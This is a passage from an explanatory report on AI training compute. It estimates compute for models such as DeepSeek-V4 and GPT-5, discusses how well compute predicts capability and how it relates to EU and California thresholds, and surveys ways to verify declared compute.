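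Many people took V3's cost to be $5.6 million, which is the 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Buying DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, rather than renting it, would cost about $52 million at $25,600 each, the middle price for an H100 used earlier. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole R&D compute bill would have been $25–58 million. This is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek may have run more or fewer experiments than those companies.

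V3 was also a small run for a large site. The gigawatt site in the example could do as many operations in just over an hour, so no outsider watching the building would notice such a run.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give parameters and tokens, but not chip-hours, which were prominent in V3's. For Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, pre-training comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That estimate doesn't depend on the hardware, so outsiders can roughly estimate V4's training compute without knowing whose chips DeepSeek used.

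People care which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 because the United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and because Huawei's Ascend chips have been much better at inference than at training. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, a Reuters report, relays Huawei's statement that DeepSeek used its chips for some of V4's training. The newsletter aiproem, in *Part 2*, reports that Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of Flash's training, and that DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had used. Other outlets went further. Fortune (2026) attributed the claim to DeepSeek instead of Huawei, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training on Ascend chips. Neither Huawei's statement nor DeepSeek's paper supports the claim that V4 was trained without Nvidia chips.

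A company could have supplied the chips for "some of the training" but almost none of the computation. For example, all of V3's post-training took only 0.2% of its chip-hours. V4's post-training probably took a larger share, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them.

The evidence for Nvidia chips comes mainly from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report that smugglers took Blackwell chips out of foreign data centres and shipped them to China, where DeepSeek used them to develop its next model. In February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model, presumably V4, on Blackwells.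 The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of the American chips, so their absence wouldn't count against the claim. A fuller copy of the article in the Deccan Herald adds that the official would not explain how the government knew.

DeepSeek's own paper offers similar evidence. It describes dividing the backward pass, the part of the calculation that works back from the error, among "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the processing units inside its chips. Models need a backward pass only in training, so DeepSeek seems to have written at least some of V4's training code for Nvidia hardware. The paper also reports testing one piece of software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speed gains it gives are for inference and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Neither detail proves which chips DeepSeek used for the main training run.

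There is also evidence that DeepSeek tried to move its training from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which attributed V4's late release partly to the switch in training software and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. This makes it more plausible that some of the training ran on Huawei chips, but it doesn't show how far the switch had progressed.

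In June, a team led by Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4 on Ascend 910C chips. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) presented this as a major advance for Chinese chips, which still struggle with training. According to Tom's Hardware, the team adjusted every parameter, which is harder than adding a small extra layer. A technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), appears to describe the same work. But the team started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained and released, so its results are not evidence of how DeepSeek made V4.

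In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. According to Chinese media, Liang also talked about a reliance on Nvidia chips for AI development. Fortune (2026) noted in July that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Momentum Works, which published excerpts, described the document only as one "claiming to be the transcript".

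Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For large training runs, they estimate that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes eight to ten Huawei chips. They conclude that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but that this doesn't show Huawei chips did the pre-training.

The compute estimate doesn't rule it out either. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Ascend 950 at about half the performance of an H100, so 16,000 of them would equal about 8,000 H100e, four times V3's cluster. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 to 146 days, with a central estimate of 49. V4-Pro needed about 40% as much computation, so 16,000 chips could have trained it in about two months, or six months at the slow end of the range.

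The practical obstacles are greater. The 950DT was not due until late 2026, months after V4's preview. The older 910C was available, but it doesn't directly support the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek uses to train its models.

News about the next model also suggests that Huawei's part in V4 was limited. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that using Ascend as the core training hardware for V5 could extend the partnership from inference to full training, which would be an odd description if Huawei's chips had already done most of V4's training. The plan is unconfirmed, since TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to unnamed industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily.

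DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference and some later stages of training, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek could settle it by releasing records of which machines ran each stage. A figure for total FLOP would not help.

### Estimates for newer models

Anyone can repeat the calculation for models whose developers publish their active parameters and tokens. The table covers pre-training only.

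| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | About 48 billion | More than 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Undisclosed; 35 trillion assumed | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

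V4-Pro's pre-training compute is only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For V3, the stages after pre-training added about 5% to the chip-hours, and the same increase would put V4-Pro over the threshold. But the European Commission lets developers exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, and this exclusion might cover V4's specialist models. DeepSeek's duties in the EU could therefore depend on how it counts a few per cent of the compute.

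The figure for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is weaker because Moonshot did not disclose the number of tokens. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used LongCat's number instead. With those inputs the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵, slightly below their published estimate. The uncertainty about the token count matters more than this difference, because K3's pre-training would fall below the EU's threshold if Moonshot used fewer than about 16 trillion tokens.

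Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence ratings. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. The rating reflects the least certain of three figures (the model's compute, parameter count and training data size), so the compute estimate may be more certain than the rating suggests.

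Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. An estimate for a closed model from 2025 or 2026 deserves the same rating if it depends mostly on guesses about the chips and the training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would have a range from about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, to about 3 × 10²⁷, far above California's.

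The assumptions behind Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5, a closed model from 2025, show where some of this uncertainty comes from. If 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at 30 to 50% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would have performed between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could have performed up to twice as much. The model probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but the low end of the 16-bit range is just under that threshold.

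## What training compute says about a model's capability

Even a good estimate of a model's training compute is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. It was better evidence in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since found ways to improve models using far fewer operations than a bigger training run would take.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average penalty it receives for giving the actual next token a low probability, and developers measure it on text they kept out of the training data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, loss depends on the amount of compute, the size of the dataset and the size of the model. The relationship is regular enough to predict, and researchers call the formulas for it scaling laws. A common one is:

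> loss = F + a ÷ Nˣ + b ÷ Dʸ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *F* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to training runs. If *x* were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the parameter term but leave the data term unchanged. A developer that increases parameters and training tokens together can expect loss to fall smoothly as compute grows.

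A forecast of loss does not predict particular skills, though. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained ten kinds of small model at several compute budgets and tested them on eleven benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks clearly rose with compute. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers, the models still scored near chance at 10²⁰ FLOP, with 50.8% correct. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores fell as compute increased.

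Much larger models do very well on WinoGrande. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would answer nearly every question correctly. The ability must have appeared somewhere between those small models and the large ones, but the scaling law for loss does not predict where.

### How well compute predicts test scores

The broadest recent test of the link comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They then fitted an equation:

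> log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(FLOP) + release period + developer + remainder

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The whole equation explains 53% of the variation in scores, and compute alone explains 32%. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

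The 32% figure probably understates the importance of compute. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of the same original, and Mertens and colleagues generally gave each version the original's token count. Versions with the same recorded compute can score quite differently, and compute can't explain those differences.

Compute explains far more at the frontier, among the most capable models of their time. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of their sample, to compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. They calculate that extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement between the two models.

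That result depends on an unofficial estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The earlier calculation from Epoch AI's cost assumptions gave only 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If those values replaced the unofficial estimate and everything else stayed the same, compute would account for roughly 65 to 93% of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the unofficial estimates and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier.

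Extra compute may also improve capability less in larger models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, enough to go from 50% to about 61%.

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives similar trends for two other tests. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, rise by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rise by around 17 points, with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models do better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

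### How fast the required compute falls

A later model can match an older one with less compute because algorithms become more efficient. Researchers usually measure this as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate, about 3× a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated 6×. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated 16× or 60×, depending on how he averaged his results.

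The differences compound quickly. The table shows what each rate would mean after two years.

| Source | Fall per year | Older FLOP that one FLOP replaces after two years | FLOP then needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher, median | 16× | 256 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²² |

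Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At the fastest rate, a developer could match a model that was once at California's compute threshold while staying below the threshold the EU uses to identify general-purpose models.

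The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The 3× figure covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and uses loss as the measure of performance. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the scores of 179 models. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Their estimate depends heavily on the family used. It is 4× a year with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1.

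Scher used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score levels, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and fitted a line through them. Two of his choices raise the rate. He included models that learned from stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude, and he included reasoning models, whose long answers improve their scores without adding to their training compute.

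Scher's results also vary widely, from about 2× a year at one score level to almost 30,000× at another. The 60× figure (57× before rounding) is an average that uses his subjective weights. A reader suspected that two models that used a great deal of compute had distorted it. Removing them lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×, so the median seems the better summary. Scher's own overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

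Scher measured catch-up, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, because a follower knows the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. So the 3,600 in the table doesn't mean the leading developer can get 3,600 times as much out of its chips after two years.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10× a year for gains in training efficiency, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The author doubts that algorithms alone could account for this and thinks much of the improvement came from better training data.

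Some of the gain from better algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large models more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 88% figure is quite uncertain because it relies on extrapolating from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of 10²³. If the pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than large ones do.

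Limits on compute would not necessarily stop methods from improving. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. This estimate covers only the experiments in the original papers, so failed attempts and later full-scale tests would add to the compute needed.

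### Reasoning training and longer thinking

Reasoning models changed the relationship between compute and capability within months. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, an early example from late 2024, to solve problems step by step. o1 also used more computation on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling.

Epoch AI compared o1 at its highest thinking setting with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably started from. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. At the slopes given earlier, getting the same gains through scale would have taken roughly 260 times as much compute for GPQA Diamond and 440 times for MATH Level 5.

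Those multiples are probably too high as a general measure. Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics and science questions because a computer can check the answers, and part of the gain came from longer thinking rather than training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates more cautiously that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

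R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek published the model's scores during training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% when reinforcement learning began to 71% after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch AI, this stage took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

These gains took unusually little compute because developers had put so little into this kind of training before. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If a developer's reasoning training started at 10% of its pre-training compute, one tenfold increase would bring it to 100%, and a second would make the whole training run more than five times as large. After that, better reasoning would again need visibly larger training runs.

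### Distillation

A developer can also save training compute by using a model that already exists. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities a stronger "teacher" model assigns to each token or, more loosely, from text the teacher generates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Meta later used its very large Llama 4 Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

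An outsider who looks only at the FLOP used to train the student will underestimate its capability. But unlike other efficiency gains, distillation only reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities. A developer that wants to surpass the best available teacher still has to find the improvement elsewhere. A low FLOP figure is therefore weaker evidence of limited capability today than it was when no strong teacher existed.

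This helps explain why capabilities spread so fast. Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that anything the best models can do will probably be widely available within a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. That would break the pattern. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for either model, so Epoch AI's view is a judgement about likely sizes and costs.

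Epoch AI illustrates the reasoning with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match it. OpenAI could then post-train the smaller model further and overtake GPT-4.5 while spending less on the final run.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, practice tasks and computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic's success in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

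On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at a high thinking setting, scores 2.65. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about a year's progress. With the same training recipe, a gain that size would take about 28 times as much compute, or anywhere from 16 to 100 times depending on which Llama family is used to estimate how capability rises with compute. An outsider who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training FLOP would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

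As of September 2025, most leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Despite the modest growth in compute for most leading models, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, listed in *Our latest work*, found strong evidence in April 2026 that progress in capabilities had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

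Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but confirming the prediction would require reliable FLOP estimates for both models.

### Do compute thresholds still find the right models?

In 2024, Hooker argued that training compute was becoming a weaker proxy for risk, while Heim and Koessler defended a compute threshold as a first filter for selecting models for closer testing. Evidence since then offers some support for both positions.

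Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued in a joint 2025 post that total training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide. The total now combines operations that have very different effects, as o1 showed. It can leave out the compute used to train teacher models and answer-grading models, which the EU allows. It also doesn't account for changes made after training, such as giving the model access to a web browser or a coding program. OpenAI's o3 does much better on some tests with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same.

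The post doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute. Before training starts, a developer decides roughly how much to use, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared across companies. New capabilities will also probably keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. If the threshold only decides which models to examine, it doesn't have to predict how dangerous they are, and including a harmless model leads to one unnecessary evaluation.

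The filter is more likely to fail by missing a capable model. If such a model stays below the threshold, nobody orders the closer tests, and reasoning training and distillation both make it easier for a capable model to stay below. The Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold, but this power helps only if it has some other reason to look at them.

Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold should track. If the aim is to catch every model with a known dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. The compute needed for an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP would drop below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in a little over two years if it fell 3× a year, and in under ten months at 16×. The regulator would soon be trying to supervise a very large number of small developers. If the aim is to examine the newest models before anyone knows what they can do,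 the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single threshold can't serve both aims.

Epoch AI and its co-writers say that updating the number would not solve the problem either, because the stages of training keep changing. They suggest combining compute with capability tests, or regulating developers as organisations instead of one model at a time. An advantage of regulating organisations is that a company with a powerful teacher model would still be covered when it released a small student model.

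In 2025 Ord asked how inference scaling affects governance. The training FLOP counted under a law don't change when a user lets the model think for longer, even if the model then solves harder problems. The cost of that extra thinking may be too low to matter for the worst risks. Scher points to research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A serious attacker could easily afford that, so he thinks it matters more whether a model can do the task at all. A reader of his post objected that cost does matter for harder tasks, at the limit of what current models can usefully do. Either way, a model could pass a safety test that allows little thinking time and still be dangerous when given more.

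### Rank, general level and particular abilities

Compute is most useful for judging which developers will stay near the frontier over several years. Efficient methods spread between developers, but a large fleet of chips is hard to copy and lets its owner run more experiments. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. The evidence doesn't support a finer ranking, because in late 2025 the ten most capable models on the scale of Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 of each other, or four to five months of progress.

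Predicting the general level of one new model is harder. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, compute efficiency varies widely among models from the same developer, with a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If an outsider knew the FLOP exactly and the equation predicted a score of 50%, the middle 80% of such models would score between roughly 35% and 65%. For a closed model, the FLOP estimate might also be wrong by a factor of 31, and that error alone could move the prediction to 24% or 76%. Reasoning training and distillation, which the equation doesn't measure directly, add further uncertainty. This rough prediction is still useful before release, when an outsider can't test the model, but a few benchmarks are better evidence after release.

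Training compute is a poor guide to any particular ability, including dangerous ones. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score (166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1) and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Developers choose which skills to train, and two models trained with the same FLOP can differ widely in a particular skill. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to MATH Level 5, the spread in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

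Neither of those tests measures a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen. The spread could be wider still for a skill that depends on a small amount of specialised data, which a developer can add or remove with almost no effect on the FLOP total. To find out whether a model has such an ability, an outsider has to test for it with the tools and thinking time that a determined user would have.

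## What verification could add with access to records and hardware

Most of the uncertainty in estimating the compute used by one training run at a gigawatt site came from the length of the run and the share of the site it used. The developer's logs record both, and a verifier, meaning a regulator, auditor or foreign inspector with some right of access, can ask for them instead of guessing. The difficulty is then confirming that the logs are accurate and complete.

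### Three things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into several tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of computing power are accurate, for example that a developer trained a model in the way it claims. The second, which they call compute accounting, is to check that known data centres have no large undeclared uses. The third is to check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. They also include testing whether declared models have the required properties, which is more about capability than compute. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, but has not been formally peer reviewed.

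Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, declares one data centre and one model trained with 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier has to find out whether the run took that many operations, whether the site's other chips did only what Larkspur declared, and whether Larkspur has another site.

Public evidence mainly helps find undeclared sites. Researchers have used satellite images, permits and company statements to locate sites with roughly half of the world's AI computing power. Baker and colleagues treat images and open sources as useful supplements to stronger methods. Public evidence also gives a rough estimate of each known site's capacity, which limits how much undeclared work could fit there. It can't confirm the compute declared for a training run, even when the run is documented as fully as DeepSeek-V3's.

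Compute accounting has to be very precise at a large site. The gigawatt site in the earlier example could pass California's threshold in about 33 hours, which is 1.5% of a 90-day period. A verifier who accounted for 98% of the site's chip-hours over that period could not rule out a run of that size. At a site with 16,000 H100e, the same run would take the whole 90 days and be hard to overlook. Baker and colleagues restrict their framework to uses of thousands of chips for several months, so it is better suited to a limit on very large runs than to the present thresholds.

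The main methods differ in what they record and in how close they are to being usable.

| Method | What it records | Who checks | What it can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Computing jobs, rent and electricity | Regulator or auditor | Whether a declared total agrees with other records | Possible now |
| Chip records | Snapshots of a model's parameters | Inspectors, on a sample of chips | Which training run a chip worked on | Design with unsolved problems |
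| Physical readings | Power or electric current | Verifier with its own sensors | Whether a chip is training, and perhaps how much | Tests on one or two chips |
| Cryptographic proofs | Codes that fix the data and calculations | Auditor, on a sample of training steps | Whether a run followed the declared procedure | Proposal for large runs |

### Logs, invoices and staff

The software that assigns jobs to chips normally records which chips ran each job and for how long. An auditor could use these records to estimate a model's compute from chip-hours and compare the result with an estimate based on the model's parameter count and training tokens. The auditor could then check records that other companies made, such as cloud invoices and electricity bills.

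DeepSeek-V3's declared 2.788 million chip-hours would have used at most about 4 gigawatt-hours, at 1,450 watts of IT power per chip. If the cluster's electricity bill for those two months showed 8 gigawatt-hours, an auditor would know the declaration was incomplete. But the auditor could hardly use the bill to distinguish 2.8 million chip-hours from 3.1 million, because chips often draw less than their rated power. An invoice for rented chips would be more precise, since it might list the chip-hours directly.

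Invoices and bills are better for checking how much compute a company used in total than for checking how it divided that compute among different uses. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool, so a bill from Amazon doesn't show how many of the chips trained a particular model. An auditor would have to rely on Anthropic's own logs for that. An audit is still the easiest method to start with because it requires no new hardware. The European Commission can already demand information from developers, and Illinois's statutory audits begin in 2028, although those audits may not cover compute.

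People who work on a training run could confirm or contradict the records. Three of the six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' framework depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three have precedents, and whistleblower programmes could start soon. How well they would work is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the organisation.

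### Records kept by the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having chips keep records that inspectors could check against a developer's declarations. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The parameters change during training depending on the data and settings, so a snapshot can help identify the run it came from.

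The developer would keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the parameters. Inspectors would choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot from those chips to a transcript. The two sides would then use a secure procedure to check that retraining from the transcript would produce that snapshot. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over hashes of the snapshots and transcripts. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents.

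Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If they choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they include at least one from an undeclared run is:

> 1 − (1 − share of chips used in the run)ⁿ

If a run used 2% of a site's chips, a sample of 150 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This assumes the chips' records are intact and cover the right period.

Sampling works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. Shavit therefore also proposed that chip-producing countries track every chip they make through the supply chain. Such a register would greatly improve on current estimates, especially of smuggled chips, but it would work much better for future chips than for those already sold.

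Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Some of the security features have since become common because they also protect customers' data, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Rival states would also have to trust the chip's supplier, which seems particularly difficult for the United States and China.

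The method would also miss training on small numbers of chips or on consumer hardware. Shavit expected the most dangerous models to keep needing large training runs, but distillation and reasoning training have since weakened that assumption.

### Measuring power and current

A verifier who doesn't trust the chip can attach a sensor to its power supply. In principle, energy use can then give an estimate of training compute:

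> FLOP ≈ (energy used − energy the chips would use while idle) ÷ energy per operation

The energy per operation depends on the type of chip, the precision of the arithmetic and how much data the chip moves, so a verifier who estimates operations from energy use has to calibrate the formula on runs with a known number of operations. Small experiments in 2026 used one or two chips that were either outdated or designed for low power. Their estimates were typically 5 to 15% off, and the error rose to about 25% when the experimenter tried to mislead the estimator. Both figures are within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers, but the experiments used short artificial workloads, while real training runs use thousands of chips.

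In other experiments, researchers tried only to determine whether a chip was training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in an Nvidia H200. Their dataset, drawn from 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, contains 930 ordinary five-second recordings and 680 in which they tried to disguise the work. Their program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not been trained on.

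*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari's program reached 98% on nine types of chip, using the chips' own sensors. Their program and Gargiulo and Kulp's also detected most attempts to disguise training. In the worst case, detection fell to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's program and 48% for Gargiulo and Kulp's, though an additional test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's back to at least 98%.

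Kimpson recorded the declared work, which was inference and idling, and trained a program to flag anything that looked different, so that he would not have to anticipate every disguise. He used one H200, with a sensor clamped around a supply cable, and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden within declared inference, usually in about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

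These are impressive results for a single chip, but they depend on good recordings of the declared work. An incomplete recording can cause constant false alarms, but the verifier can at least see from these that something is wrong. Other flaws can make the monitor miss training and raise no alarm at all. Checking whether the monitor flags a known training run exposes some of these failures, but not all. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it.

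A real data centre is much larger and more varied. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about a four-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total. If each of the roughly 50,000 chips in Abilene's first building produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get about 5,700 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on one alarm. A verifier would probably look for thousands of chips changing their behaviour together, which a large training run should cause, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

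Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not measure training compute, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. The verifier would need the developer's records to tell a model's training attempts from its answers to customers. The monitor's readings could help with compute accounting by confirming that a site declared as inference-only was not updating a model, but they would not show which model the inference served.

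### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person prove a statement to another without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a run followed a declared procedure and stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without handing over the model or its data.

Existing systems for proving that a computation was done correctly are far too slow for a large training run. One of them can prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes, but training a frontier model takes millions of passes through a much larger model. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

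*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only randomly chosen parts of a training run. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the dataset, the model's design and its starting parameters. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate calculations, while a device on the network independently recorded hashes of the data passing between machines. An auditor could then choose a step, and the developer would repeat it and produce a proof that the results matched the published hashes.

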